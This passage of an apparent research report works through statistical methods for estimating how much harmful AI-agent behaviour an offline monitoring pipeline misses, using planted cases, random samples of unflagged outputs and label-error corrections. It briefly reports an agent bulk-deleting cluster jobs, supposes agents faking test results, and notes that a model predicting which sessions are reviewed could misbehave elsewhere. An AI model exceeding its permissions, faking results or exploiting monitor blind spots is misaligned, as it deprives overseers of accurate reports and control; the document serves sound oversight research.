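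The filter could still be worth having. If reviewers had time for only 74 outputs and picked them at random from stage one's flags, they would find 0.4 harmful ones on average, instead of the 20 they find with the filter. Dropping most of the harmful outputs it receives is a serious weakness only if the company has the resources for a better filter or underestimates how many this one drops.

It also matters which true positives the filter loses. Zvi thought that losses close to random would be worrying but probably tolerable, because the remaining rates were still high enough to catch problems. With an end-to-end recall of 20%, an agent that misbehaved ten times would have about an 89% chance of being caught at least once, if the detections were independent. If the filter always dropped that kind of misbehaviour, the chance would be zero. Both filters could have the same overall recall, so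 the company needs to plant several cases of each kind of misbehaviour and report the results for each kind separately.

### Testing each stage on what reaches it

If a company runs the same planted cases through each stage separately, the product of the two recalls can be far from the pipeline's true recall. Suppose half of the planted cases are security breaches and half are careless deletions of other people's work. Stage two forwards 90% of the breaches it receives and 20% of the deletions. The table compares two versions of stage one:

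| | Stage one is better at breaches | Stage one is better at deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Stage-one recall on breaches | 90% | 10% |
| Stage-one recall on deletions | 10% | 90% |
| Stage-one recall on all planted cases | 50% | 50% |
| Stage-two recall on all planted cases | 55% | 55% |
| Product of the two | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| Stage-two recall on what stage one flagged | 83% | 27% |
| True end-to-end recall | 41.5% | 13.5% |

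Stage two handles breaches well but tends to drop deletions, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview's two bulk deletions of cluster jobs. It therefore drops a larger share of the cases it receives when stage one is better at catching deletions than breaches.

To avoid the error, the company should let each stage pass its planted cases on to the next, as it would real outputs. Each stage should also receive the cases in the form it normally would. If a researcher normally reads a summary, a test that shows them the full transcript will not detect a summary that leaves out the harmful step.

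Once the company has a set of planted cases, it can rerun them through the automated stages whenever it changes a filter. That would address a gap at Anthropic, which updates its second-stage filters without checking the effect on recall. But if engineers keep adjusting a filter until it catches the same cases, it may catch little else, so the company should keep some cases out of this tuning and regularly make new ones.

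### Following a case to a reviewer's decision

Catching a harmful transcript also requires a person to recognise it, and the running example assumes that reviewers always do. Anthropic's April test stopped when the second stage surfaced a transcript, so it didn't measure what a researcher would have decided. Anthropic also said it had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch a misaligned model. It expected them to catch blatant cases but thought they might miss subtler ones that left no clear evidence.

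To test this last step, the company has to hide from reviewers which cases it planted. Someone outside the review team can keep the list and reveal the test after the reviewer records a decision but before colleagues start an investigation. The company must also leave planted cases out of its counts of real harm.

Such tests take little of reviewers' time. If the company planted ten cases a week and 40% got through the filters, reviewers would read four of them, which is 8% of the roughly 50 trajectories that Anthropic's researchers read each week. After 20 weeks, the company would have results for 200 cases. Planting many more could distort the test, because reviewers who often see harmful transcripts will probably read more carefully than usual.

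GovAI argues that outsiders cannot judge offline monitoring from what companies now publish. It made five recommendations to them:

1. Report the share of outputs that monitors read, for each type of deployment.
2. Report the share of synthetic attacks that the pipeline sends to human review.
3. Report the share of those attacks that reviewers escalate.
4. Report how much time passes between an attack and its detection.
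5. Make synthetic attacks similar to the real attacks that a model might carry out.

Suppose a company's monitors read 80% of its outputs, 40% of the planted cases they read reach a reviewer, and reviewers escalate 75% of those. Overall recall is then 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.75, or 24%. If the company instead planted its cases in ordinary traffic, before it sampled outputs for monitoring, the share that reaches reviewers already accounts for the 80% coverage, and multiplying by 0.8 would count it twice. A company that reports these figures therefore needs to say where in the pipeline it planted the cases.

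The delay matters because offline monitoring can only help people deal with an action after it happens. In April, Anthropic described offline monitoring as a defence against threats the company can recover from. If an agent copied a model's weights to an outside server, finding out a week later might be too late, even if the monitor had a recall of 100%. Planted cases make the delay easy to measure because the tester knows when each one was planted.

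These recommendations would help outside reviewers, who often have little other evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed the August report for METR, was based solely on Anthropic's internal version of that report. The reviewers could therefore question the company's reasoning about its monitors, but they had no way to plant cases of their own.

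GovAI's last recommendation is the hardest to carry out, because nobody has a collection of real attacks by misaligned models to copy. Anthropic says that building alignment evaluations that represent how an AI system behaves in deployment is an open research problem.

### Reweighting by type of case

If planted cases differ from real ones only in their mix of types, the company can correct for the difference. Suppose it plants 200 cases, 90% obvious and 10% subtle, because obvious ones are easier to write. The pipeline catches 171 of the 180 obvious cases (95%) and 6 of the 20 subtle ones (30%). Recall on the whole set is 177 out of 200, or 88.5%.

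Now suppose that real harm has the reverse mix, with 10% obvious and 90% subtle. The company should weight each type's recall by its share of real harm:

recall on real harm = 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 30% = 36.5%

The pipeline misses almost two in three harmful outputs, although the unweighted estimate was about one in nine. The usual 95% confidence interval for the unweighted catch rate is about 83% to 93%, so readers couldn't detect the error from the interval.

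The corrected figure is much less precise because it depends almost entirely on 20 subtle cases. The monitor caught six of them, and the interval for that rate runs from 12% to 54%, so recall on real harm could be anywhere from about 20% to 58%. If the company had planted 20 obvious cases and 180 subtle ones, with the same recall on each type, the range would have been about 30% to 43%. It is therefore better to plant more cases of the types that are probably common in reality and hard to catch than of the types that are easiest to produce.

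Pooling Anthropic's four sets from February has the same problem. The pooled recall would be about 93%, but 187 of the 275 cases come from one set, and there is no reason to think real sabotage would occur in those proportions.

The company usually doesn't know the real mix of obvious and subtle harm, but it can estimate it by combining its confirmed flags with the planted results. The flags alone would overstate the share of obvious cases, because the pipeline catches those more often. Suppose reviewers have confirmed 73 real harmful outputs, 19 obvious and 54 subtle. The pipeline catches 95% of obvious cases, so there were about 19 ÷ 0.95 = 20 of them. It catches 30% of subtle ones, so there were about 54 ÷ 0.30 = 180. The total is about 200, so recall is about 73 ÷ 200, or 36.5%, which matches the earlier answer without assuming the mix.

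This estimate is even more sensitive to recall on the subtle cases. If that recall were 12%, there would be about 450 subtle harmful outputs rather than 180, and overall recall would be 15%. If it were 54%, there would be about 100, and overall recall would be 61%.

A company that doesn't trust its estimate of the mix can still report recall for each type. If every real harmful output belongs to one of these types and is as easy to catch as the planted cases of that type, overall recall lies between the lowest and highest of these figures, here 30% and 95%, whatever the mix. The second condition is more doubtful, because planted cases that seem subtle to people may be obvious to a monitor, and a capable model may hide sabotage better than anyone who writes test cases.

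Reweighting also fails when the pipeline never catches a type of harm. In World C, planted cases would show that the monitor's recall on faked test results was about zero. Reviewers would have confirmed no real cases, so reweighting would mean dividing zero by zero, which gives no estimate of how many there were. The company would know that its monitor could not detect faked results, but it would not know whether its agents had faked none or 900.

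## How many unflagged outputs must be sampled

To find out how often its agents fake test results, the company has to read a random sample of real outputs that the monitor did not flag. The fraction of the sample that is harmful estimates the rate of harm among all unflagged outputs, which is the term missing from Begg and Greenes's formula.

Suppose in World B the company reads 11,000 random unflagged outputs and finds 10 harmful ones. That is one in 1,100, which implies 900 among all 990,000 unflagged outputs. If the company knows that stage one flagged 100 harmful outputs, it can estimate stage-one recall at 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. This estimate doesn't require a bell curve, a second monitor or a guess about what kinds of harm exist.

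The drawback is the amount of reading required. With only ten misses found, the 95% confidence interval for the total number of misses runs from about 430 to 1,660, so recall could be anywhere from 6% to 19%. In World A, where there are only 50 misses, the company would have to read about 198,000 unflagged outputs to find ten.

### What a clean sample rules out

Most samples of a realistic size will contain no harm at all. That doesn't show that the monitor misses nothing, but it does limit how much it can be missing. If a share p of unflagged outputs is harmful, the chance that n random ones are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately:

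95% upper limit on the rate of harm = 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who had never had a particular complication and were tempted to report a risk of zero. They credited the formula to Hanley and advised using it for samples of more than 30.

To rule out more than 900 misses among 990,000 unflagged outputs, the company has to show that fewer than one in 1,100 of them is a miss. That takes 3 × 1,100 = 3,300 clean reviews, meaning reviews that turn up no misses. Ruling out more than 50 misses takes 59,400. The table shows what clean samples of different sizes would establish if stage one had flagged 50 harmful outputs. The last column assumes 50 reviews a week, as at Anthropic.

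| Clean reviews | Most misses consistent with the sample | Lowest stage-one recall consistent with it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,970 | 2% | 20 weeks |
| 3,300 | 900 | 5% | 15 months |
| 10,000 | 297 | 14% | 4 years |
| 59,400 | 50 | 50% | 23 years |

To show that recall was at least 90%, the company would have to rule out six or more misses. It would need to review about 390,000 unflagged outputs, nearly two in five of the total, and find no misses among them.

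A sample of 3,300 is still useful, because it would usually distinguish World A from World B. It has about an 85% chance of being clean in World A and a 5% chance in World B. But a clean result would show only that the company's recall was above 5%.

In World A, the larger sample of 59,400 random unflagged outputs would contain three harmful ones on average, with only about a 5% chance of containing none. So a company whose monitor misses half of all harm can't expect to prove that the monitor catches the other half by finding no harm in a sample that large. It would have to estimate the number of misses from the few harmful outputs it finds and accept a wide interval around that estimate.

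### Sampling the discards first

The 9,800 discards are a much smaller pool than the unflagged outputs, and a larger share of them are harmful. In World A, about one discard in 980 is harmful, compared with one unflagged output in 19,800. A random sample of 1,000 discards would contain about one harmful output in World A and six in World B. If the company treated three or more harmful outputs in the sample as a sign of World B, it would be wrong about 7% of the time in World A and 5% of the time in World B.

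The sample can also be used to estimate stage-two recall. One harmful output among the 1,000 sampled discards implies about 10 among all 9,800. Reviewers confirmed 40 harmful outputs among those stage two forwarded, so it forwarded about 40 of 50, or 80%. Six harmful outputs in the sample would imply about 59 among all discards and a recall of 40%.

At 50 reviews a week, this would take 20 weeks. It is probably the best first use of a small budget, particularly for a company that changes its second-stage filters without testing them. But it can't measure what stage one missed or distinguish World A from World C, which have the same 10 harmful discards.

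### Reading suspicious outputs more often

The company can get more from the same number of reviews by reading outputs with high suspicion scores more often than others. It then has to correct for having done so. The inclusion probability is the known chance that a given output is drawn for review. In 1952, Horvitz and Thompson published an estimate that uses these probabilities:

estimated number of harmful outputs = sum of (1 ÷ inclusion probability) over the harmful outputs found

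Weighting each harmful output found by one divided by its chance of review makes the estimate right on average, because a harmful output with a one in 20 chance of review adds 20 to the estimate one time in 20 and nothing the rest of the time. The suspicion score affects only which outputs people review, so a poor score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

If the draws are independent, each harmful output adds (1 ÷ inclusion probability) − 1 to the variance of the estimate, which is close to 1 ÷ inclusion probability when that probability is small. With 3,000 reviews spread evenly over 990,000 unflagged outputs, each output has a 1 in 330 chance of review. In World A, the 50 misses give a variance of about 50 × 330 = 16,500. The standard error is the square root of this, about 128, more than twice the number being estimated.

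Now suppose that 40 of the 50 misses are among the 9,900 outputs that scored just below the threshold, and the other 10 are among the remaining 980,100. The best way to divide the reviews between the two groups is Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. SAS's *The SURVEYSELECT Procedure*, a software manual, gives the formula:

share of reviews for a group = N × S ÷ (sum of N × S over all groups)

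N is the number of outputs in the group, and S is the standard deviation of the quantity being measured. When an output is either harmful or not and harm is rare, N × S is close to the square root of the number of outputs times the number of harmful ones:

| | Just below the threshold | All other unflagged outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 9,900 | 980,100 |
| Harmful outputs | 40 | 10 |
| N × S | 629 | 3,131 |
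| Share of reviews | 17% | 83% |
| Reviews, out of 3,000 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Outputs that each find represents | 19.8 | 392 |

The variance is now about 40 × 19.8 + 10 × 392 = 4,712, so the standard error falls from 128 to about 69. The company would need to review about 10,500 outputs to get the same precision if it sampled evenly.

The group further from the threshold gets 83% of the reviews, though it has only a fifth of the misses, because it is 99 times as large as the near-threshold group and each miss in it adds far more uncertainty. An output near the threshold is still about 20 times as likely to be reviewed. If the company split its reviews equally between the two groups, the standard error would rise to about 82.

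If the company read only outputs near the threshold, its estimate would look much more precise, with a standard error of about 10. But the estimate would be 40 on average, however many misses were in the low-scoring group. In World C, the company would never find a faked test result. With 2,500 reviews in the low-scoring group, it has about a 90% chance of finding at least one faked result or other miss there, even if nobody suspects that agents fake their results.

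Neyman allocation requires a guess about how harm is distributed, and the gain depends on how well the monitor's scores track harm. Under the bell-curve model used earlier for World A, only about 13 of the 50 misses would score just below the threshold, so the best allocation would reduce the standard error only from 128 to 116. A company can start with a rough guess and change the allocation between rounds as it learns more. A bad guess wastes reviews, but the estimate remains unbiased as long as every output has some chance of review and the company records that chance.

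### Outputs with little or no chance of review

The estimate is right on average across all possible samples, but the company draws only one, and finding a single miss with a tiny inclusion probability can change the estimate greatly. With the allocation in the table, there is about a one in 40 chance that the 2,500 sampled low-scoring outputs include one of World A's 10 low-scoring misses. If they do, that miss alone adds 392 to the estimate, although there are only 50 misses in total. Otherwise, the estimate is too low on average because it leaves out all the low-scoring misses.

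*Inverse Probability Weighting* (Datta and Polson, 2026) retells a story that the statistician Basu used to make fun of this property. A circus owner wants to estimate the total weight of 50 elephants by weighing one of typical size. The circus statistician insists on a random draw, and gives that elephant a 99% chance of selection and each of the others a chance of one in 4,900. If the typical elephant is drawn, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate for the whole herd is 100/99 of its weight. If the largest elephant is drawn, the estimate is 4,900 times its weight.

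As a remedy, Hájek suggested dividing the estimate by the sum of the sampling weights and multiplying by the known size of the herd. The estimate is then 50 times the weight of whichever elephant is drawn. Datta and Polson note that this version is usually more accurate but slightly biased. It would not help with the design above, because when a company fixes the number of reviews in each group, the sampling weights already add up to the number of outputs and the two estimates are identical.

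Another option is to limit the weights. Zong, Zhu and Zou do this in *Improved Horvitz-Thompson estimator in survey sampling* (2019) by raising the smallest inclusion probabilities to a threshold when they calculate the estimate. In one simulation, a third of the population had a selection probability of 0.001, which they treated as 0.08. The mean squared error fell by 37%. Nearly all the remaining error was bias, because the estimate gave too little weight to that third of the population.

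This bias would be dangerous because the outputs that lose weight are the ones the monitor scored as least suspicious, so the estimate would undercount its worst failures. If the company counted each low-scoring find as 20 outputs instead of 392, it would estimate about 46 low-scoring misses in World C, where there are 910. It is safer to limit the weight of any single find by setting a minimum inclusion probability before drawing the sample.

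Weighting cannot correct for outputs that have no chance of review. A company might exclude sessions from users who opted out of monitoring, traffic that it doesn't log, or outputs that never received a score. The sample then provides no information about misses among them, and the company should report recall only for the traffic it could have sampled. If privacy is the reason for the exclusion, a very small sample under strict access rules would still be more informative than none.

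### How Pinterest measures harmful content

Pinterest has sampled in this way every day for more than a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the company estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. Each day, it gives every item that users saw a sampling weight:

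weight = views^ν × (risk score^γ + ε)

The risk score comes from the models Pinterest uses to enforce its rules. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect an item's selection probability, and Pinterest normally sets both to 1. The small constant ε keeps that probability above zero for every item. New items without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median, so they can be sampled too. Pinterest then weights each sampled item by one divided by its selection probability.

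In three policy areas, the share of violating items was 6 to 11 times as high in samples drawn using the risk score as in samples drawn by views alone. But relying too heavily on the score widens the confidence interval. Dobi and colleagues simulated a case where 0.5% of items broke the rules, sampling 10,000 items at each of several values of γ, which controls how strongly the score affects sampling. Raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by about 46%. At γ = 4, about 20% of the sample was violating, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1 because a few low-risk items with very large weights dominated the result. They recommend the smallest γ that produces enough violating items.

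In a test with a severely degraded risk score, the interval became 63% wider, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth. An AI company could therefore use an imperfect monitor's scores to choose the sample for estimating what that monitor misses.

Pinterest's system measures how common violating content is, not how much of it a filter catches. An AI company could use the same kind of sample to estimate its base rate and calculate stage-one recall from it. Pinterest also weights each item by its views. An AI company would normally count each output once, though it could give more weight to outputs from agents with wider access.

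Human reviewers alone could not label samples as large as Pinterest's. Pinterest uses a language model to label 10,000 to 100,000 items a day per policy area, and people check a random subsample of the labels. At 50,000 a day, an AI company in World A could label 350,000 random unflagged outputs in a week, of which about 18 would be harmful. Reviewers who read 50 a week would need about 135 years to read that many. However, agent transcripts take longer to read than social media posts, and when harm is this rare, harmless outputs wrongly labeled harmful can outnumber the truly harmful ones even if the model seldom makes that mistake.

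### Testing the discard pile in lawsuits

In American lawsuits, each side often has to search millions of documents and hand over the relevant ones. Lawyers find these with keyword searches or software. In an elusion test, people check what the search missed by reading a random sample of the documents it left out, known as the null set or discard pile. Elusion is the share of the null set that is relevant, so it corresponds to the rate of harm among unflagged outputs, not to the miss rate.

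Courts have sometimes had to decide whether such a sample is necessary. In City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt, the defendants offered to discuss further searches if the plaintiffs believed certain kinds of documents were missing. This resembles checking a monitor's unflagged outputs only after someone complains. The plaintiffs instead wanted a random sample of the null set. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the court found the sample reasonable and proportionate to a case with so much at stake.

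EDRM's *A Request for “Three-Strata Validation” Was Denied* (2026) describes a more recent dispute over which documents to sample. Both sides accepted a random sample of the documents that reviewers had marked as irrelevant. The plaintiffs also wanted samples of the documents marked as relevant and of those excluded from the review, but the court refused. Without a sample of the excluded documents, the test can't show how many of them were relevant. Similarly, an AI company that samples only the traffic its monitor reads can't estimate how many bad outputs are in the rest.

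Lawyers often choose a sample size that would be far too small for rare harm. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on 2,399 documents, which is enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. Two percentage points of 990,000 unflagged outputs is 19,800 outputs, or 22 times the number of misses in World B. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that people should simply state the sample size instead of presenting it as a margin of error. If all 2,399 sampled outputs were clean, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 1,240 misses. But a sample of this size would have about an 11% chance of being clean even in World B.

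Another common practice is to keep searching until a sample contains no relevant documents. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, show why this is misleading. If the sample contains a relevant document, the lawyers resume the search and draw another sample later. The more samples they draw, the more likely one is to be clean by luck. Suppose a company in World B tests its monitor with 3,300 random unflagged outputs, and each time it finds harm, it makes a useless adjustment and tests again. Each test has a 5% chance of coming out clean, but the chance of at least one clean result in five tests is more than 20%.

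Lewis and colleagues propose a rule that avoids this. Before the search begins, people label a random sample of all the documents. The lawyers then search until they have found a fixed number of the relevant documents in that sample. To be 95% confident of at least 80% recall, they must find all the relevant documents if the sample contains 14, 28 if it contains 30, and 45 if it contains 50.

An AI company could similarly lower its monitor's threshold until it flagged 28 of 30 randomly found harmful outputs, but it would first have to find those 30. If 1% of documents are relevant, a rate Lewis and colleagues consider typical or even low for legal cases, finding 30 relevant ones takes about 3,000 random documents. Finding 30 harmful outputs would take about 300,000 random outputs in World A and about 30,000 in World C. But most of the 30 in World C would be faked test results with average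 monitor scores, so the monitor would have to flag most of its traffic to catch 28 of them.

### Withholding medical alerts at random

*Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen, 2022) applies random checking to software that advises doctors not to order a laboratory test when its result is predictable. If doctors follow the advice, nobody learns what the result would have been. The tests they still order are the ones whose results are hard to predict, so the software appears to become less accurate once doctors use it.

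Corbin and colleagues propose withholding a random share of the alerts. If the software withholds 5% of them, doctors order those tests as usual, and each result gets a weight of 20. They simulated this with real hospital records for haematocrit, troponin I and sodium blood tests. Using only the results that remained, they underestimated the models' ability to tell normal from abnormal results by up to 20%. With the weights, they recovered the true figures on average, but the estimates became much less precise as the withheld share approached zero.

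Hospitals could instead estimate how often doctors ignore an alert and use that as the probability. Corbin and colleagues advise against this because doctors may ignore alerts for reasons that the records don't contain. Random selection avoids this problem. The same argument applies to AI companies that would rather use outputs that staff happened to read than draw a random sample.

### Random monitoring is not random review

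Several of Anthropic's monitors read only a random share of some kinds of traffic. People still see only what these monitors flag, so this does not provide the random sample that the method needs. Suppose a monitor reads a random 0.2% of traffic and flags three outputs. The company can estimate that the monitor would have flagged about 1,500 if it had read everything. This estimate helps the company judge how much it misses through low coverage, but not how many harmful outputs the monitor would read and pass.

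If people instead read a random 0.2% of the 990,000 unflagged outputs, or 1,980 outputs, they would find about 0.1 harmful outputs on average in World A and 1.8 in World B. These numbers are small, but unlike the first set, they depend on how many harmful outputs the monitor missed.

The company could send the random sample to a stronger monitor and have people check what it flags. This could reveal some of the first monitor's misses, but to estimate the rest, people would also need to review a random share of the outputs the stronger monitor passed.

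### A workable design

Suppose the 1,000,000 outputs in the running example come from ten weeks of traffic, and the company can do 400 extra reviews a week. If each review takes ten minutes, that is about 67 hours of work a week, or roughly two full-time reviewers.

The company first has to store every output's score, the version of each filter that handled it, and the stage that dropped it. Each week it draws 100 discards, 50 outputs from just below the threshold, and 250 from the rest of the unflagged traffic. It should also set aside a few reviews for traffic that the monitor did not read. Outputs from the same session may share the same problem, so it is better to spread the sample over as many sessions as possible.

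The company should draw the sample in secret, after the outputs are complete. Otherwise staff might handle the chosen sessions differently, and a model that could predict which sessions people would read might misbehave in the others. Reviewers should not know whether an output was sampled, flagged or planted. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that legal reviewers are biased if they know that every document they are reading was originally judged irrelevant. The company can avoid this by mixing the sampled outputs with ordinary flagged outputs and planted cases.

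One week's sample is too small to be informative, so the company pools results across weeks. The table shows how many harmful outputs the company should find on average after ten weeks if 80% of World B's misses score just below the threshold, as in World A.

| Group | Reviews | Outputs that each find represents | Finds in World A | Finds in World B | Finds in World C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discards | 1,000 | 9.8 | 1.0 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
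| Just below the threshold | 500 | 19.8 | 2.0 | 36 | 2.0 |
| All other unflagged outputs | 2,500 | 392 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

People could not tell these three worlds apart by reviewing only flagged outputs, but here the worlds usually look different. World B has many finds near the threshold, and World C has finds in places where World A almost never has any.

If the company finds one harmful discard, two harmful outputs just below the threshold and none in the last group, the estimated number of misses is 9.8 + 2 × 19.8, or about 49. Reviewers confirmed 40 harmful outputs, so estimated end-to-end recall is 40 out of 89, or 45%. The true recall in World A is 40%.

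That estimate needs a confidence interval, and the usual method of adding and subtracting two standard errors works poorly. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, tested nine methods. In simulations based on legal searches, intervals from the standard normal approximation contained the true recall only 86% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. One such interval for a real search had an upper limit of 107%. The approximation fails because it estimates no uncertainty for a group whose sample contains no finds.

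Webber recommends adding half a relevant and half an irrelevant document to each group's sample counts. The adjusted counts give a range of plausible rates of relevant documents for each group. A computer draws a rate for each group at random from these ranges, calculates recall, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the recall values form the interval, which contained the true recall about 95% of the time in Webber's simulations.

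This method gives an end-to-end recall of roughly 4% to 55% for the company's ten weeks of results. The low end comes almost entirely from the last group, where 2,500 reviews that found nothing can't rule out nearly 1,000 misses. If the company published only the 45% estimate, readers wouldn't know that 4% was also possible. Webber notes that people who evaluate their own searches have an incentive to draw small samples, since a small sample is less likely to contain a miss. A company should therefore publish the number of reviews and finds in each group along with the interval.

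Continuing at the same rate for a year would give 13,000 reviews in the last group. In World C, these would contain about 12 harmful outputs, so the company would almost certainly discover that its agents were faking test results. In World A, the company would have about an 88% chance of finding nothing.

The company should decide before the first draw when it will calculate the results and what would allow it to sample less. If it checks four times a year and wants at most a 5% chance overall of being misled, it can allow a 1.25% chance at each check. After n clean reviews, the upper limit on the rate of harm is then about 4.4 ÷ n instead of 3 ÷ n. A year of clean reviews would rule out more than about 330 misses per million outputs in the last group. If the estimates for the other groups were right, end-to-end recall would be at least about 10%.

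When reviewers find a harmful output in the random sample, the company should keep it in the count even if it fixes the monitor the next day. Staff should also search for similar cases, but those don't belong in the estimate because they weren't drawn at random. The company can also test later versions of the monitor on the harmful outputs from the random sample. With their original sampling weights, these outputs form a small test set of real misses in which each kind of harm has roughly the same share as in the traffic.

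## Errors in the labels given to sampled outputs

Reviewers sometimes overlook harm or mark a harmless output as harmful, but estimates from random samples assume that their labels are correct. When harm is rare, even a careful reviewer can produce more false positives than true positives.

Suppose reviewers read 3,300 random unflagged outputs and wrongly mark 0.1% of the harmless ones. They make about 3.3 false finds in either world:

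| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| True finds, on average | 0.17 | 3.0 |
| False finds, on average | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Misses the company would estimate | 1,040 | 1,890 |
| Actual misses | 50 | 900 |
| Stage-one recall the company would estimate | 5% | 5% |
| Actual stage-one recall | 50% | 10% |

False finds distort the estimate even more when the company weights its sample. In the ten-week design, each find among the low-scoring outputs represents 392 outputs. The 2,500 reviews in that group would produce about 2.5 false finds, which would add about 980 misses to the estimate. World A would then look like World C, where reviewers should make about 2.3 true finds in the same group.

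Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest found that false positives matter far more than overlooked violations when violations are rare. If 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a labeller that catches 90% of violations and wrongly marks 0.1% of other content as violations will measure a rate 90% too high. About half of the violations it reports will be false. Overlooking half of all violations at most halves the measured rate, but false positives can inflate it many times over. Among World A's unflagged outputs, the same labeller would measure a rate 21 times the true one.

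An error rate of 0.1% is also hard to achieve. In one policy area, Pinterest's best AI configurations had a false-positive rate 2.7 percentage points below that of a single trained reviewer, so the reviewer must have wrongly marked at least 2.7% of the harmless test items as violations. Test sets probably contain more borderline cases than ordinary traffic, but a company still can't assume that its reviewers almost never make this mistake.

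### Rechecking the finds

The simplest remedy is for an expert to recheck every output that a reviewer marks, which in the example means only three to six outputs. If the expert removes 95% of the false finds, about 0.17 are expected to remain. That hardly affects the estimate in World B, but in World A it equals the expected number of true finds, so the company would still estimate twice as many misses as there are.

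Having an expert recheck the reviewers' finds doesn't recover harm that the reviewers overlooked, because the expert never sees those outputs. If reviewers in World B catch 60% of the harm they read, they make 1.8 true finds on average instead of 3. The company would then estimate 540 misses instead of 900, and stage-one recall of 16% instead of 10%.

That calculation assumes that reviewers found all 100 harmful outputs among the flagged ones. If they overlooked 40% of those too, the company would count 60 caught and 540 missed, which gives the correct recall of 10%. But the errors cancel only if reviewers overlook the same share of harmful outputs in the flagged and unflagged groups. They probably overlook a larger share in the unflagged group, where harm is rarer and may be subtler, so the estimated recall will tend to be too high.

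When reviewers overlook harm, a company can also conclude less from a clean sample. If reviewers catch only half of the harm they read, 3,300 clean reviews put the upper limit on misses at 1,800 instead of 900.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If a company knows its labeller's error rates, it can correct for them. Let r be the labeller's recall and f its false-positive rate, the share of harmless outputs that it marks as harmful. Then:

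measured rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction that the epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (measured rate − f) ÷ (r − f)

Suppose an AI model with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% labels 350,000 random unflagged outputs in World A. It marks about 366 outputs as harmful, of which 350 are harmless. From this count, the formula correctly estimates 50 misses among all 990,000 unflagged outputs.

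The correction fails if the company is even slightly wrong about f. Suppose the company believes f is 0.1% when the true value is 0.105%. The model would mark about 383 outputs, and the company would estimate 105 misses, more than twice the true number. If f were 0.095%, the model would mark about 348 outputs, fewer than the company expects from false positives alone, so the estimate would be negative.

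People would have to check about 1.5 million harmless outputs to measure f to within 0.005 percentage points with 95% confidence. The running example has 990,000 unflagged outputs, so it would be easier to read them all. Dobi and colleagues found that f is the largest source of uncertainty when violations are rare, so Pinterest bases the size of its checks on how many harmless items it needs. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate and applies the correction only when f reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the labeller's bias could be mistaken for a real trend. In the World A example, f is 96% of the measured rate.

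The company also has to measure the error rates on outputs like those it sampled. Pinterest estimates them from a random subsample drawn in the same way as its main sample, because a labeller may do better or worse on a convenient test set. When harm is rare, a random subsample can be used to estimate f but contains too few harmful outputs to estimate r. The company can estimate r from planted cases, provided they are as hard to recognise as real harm.

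*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows when an AI judge with this correction gives a more precise estimate than people working alone with the same number of human labels. If the judge is equally accurate on harmful and harmless outputs, the paper's result implies that the judge helps only when harm is more common than its errors. A judge that is wrong 0.1% of the time therefore helps only if more than about 0.1% of outputs are harmful. The rate of harm is slightly lower than that even among World B's unflagged outputs.

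None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two AI responses is better, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had AI models check each other's answers to exam questions. The correction could save human labels in only 6 of 56 pairings on a text exam and in none on an exam with images. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time about GPT-5.5's answers, but correcting its judgements would have taken about four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. More AI labels would not have helped, because they don't reduce uncertainty about the judge's error rates.

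When people have labelled only a few cases, the estimates of the judge's error rates can also be implausible. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) restrict these error rates to a range that the human labels support and estimate them together with the true rate. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or 30% when they allowed the judge's accuracy to vary with its confidence. These gains are useful but much too small to make up for the shortage of harmful outputs in World A.

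### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference, combines many AI labels with a few human ones without estimating r and f separately. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023. In World B, it would work as follows:

1. An AI model with the same error rates as before labels 350,000 random unflagged outputs and marks 636, or 0.182%.
2. The model and human reviewers separately label another 10,000 random unflagged outputs. People find about 9 harmful. The model marks about 18, made up of 8 of those 9 and 10 harmless ones.
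3. The company subtracts the human rate from the model's rate on these 10,000 outputs, which gives 0.091%.
4. It subtracts this difference from the model's rate in the large sample. The result is 0.182% − 0.091% = 0.091%, or 900 misses among all unflagged outputs.

If both samples are random and people label correctly, the estimate is right on average, however inaccurate the model is. Its precision does depend on the model. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance, which is approximately:

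variance ≈ measured rate ÷ AI-labelled outputs + share of outputs on which model and people disagree ÷ human-labelled outputs

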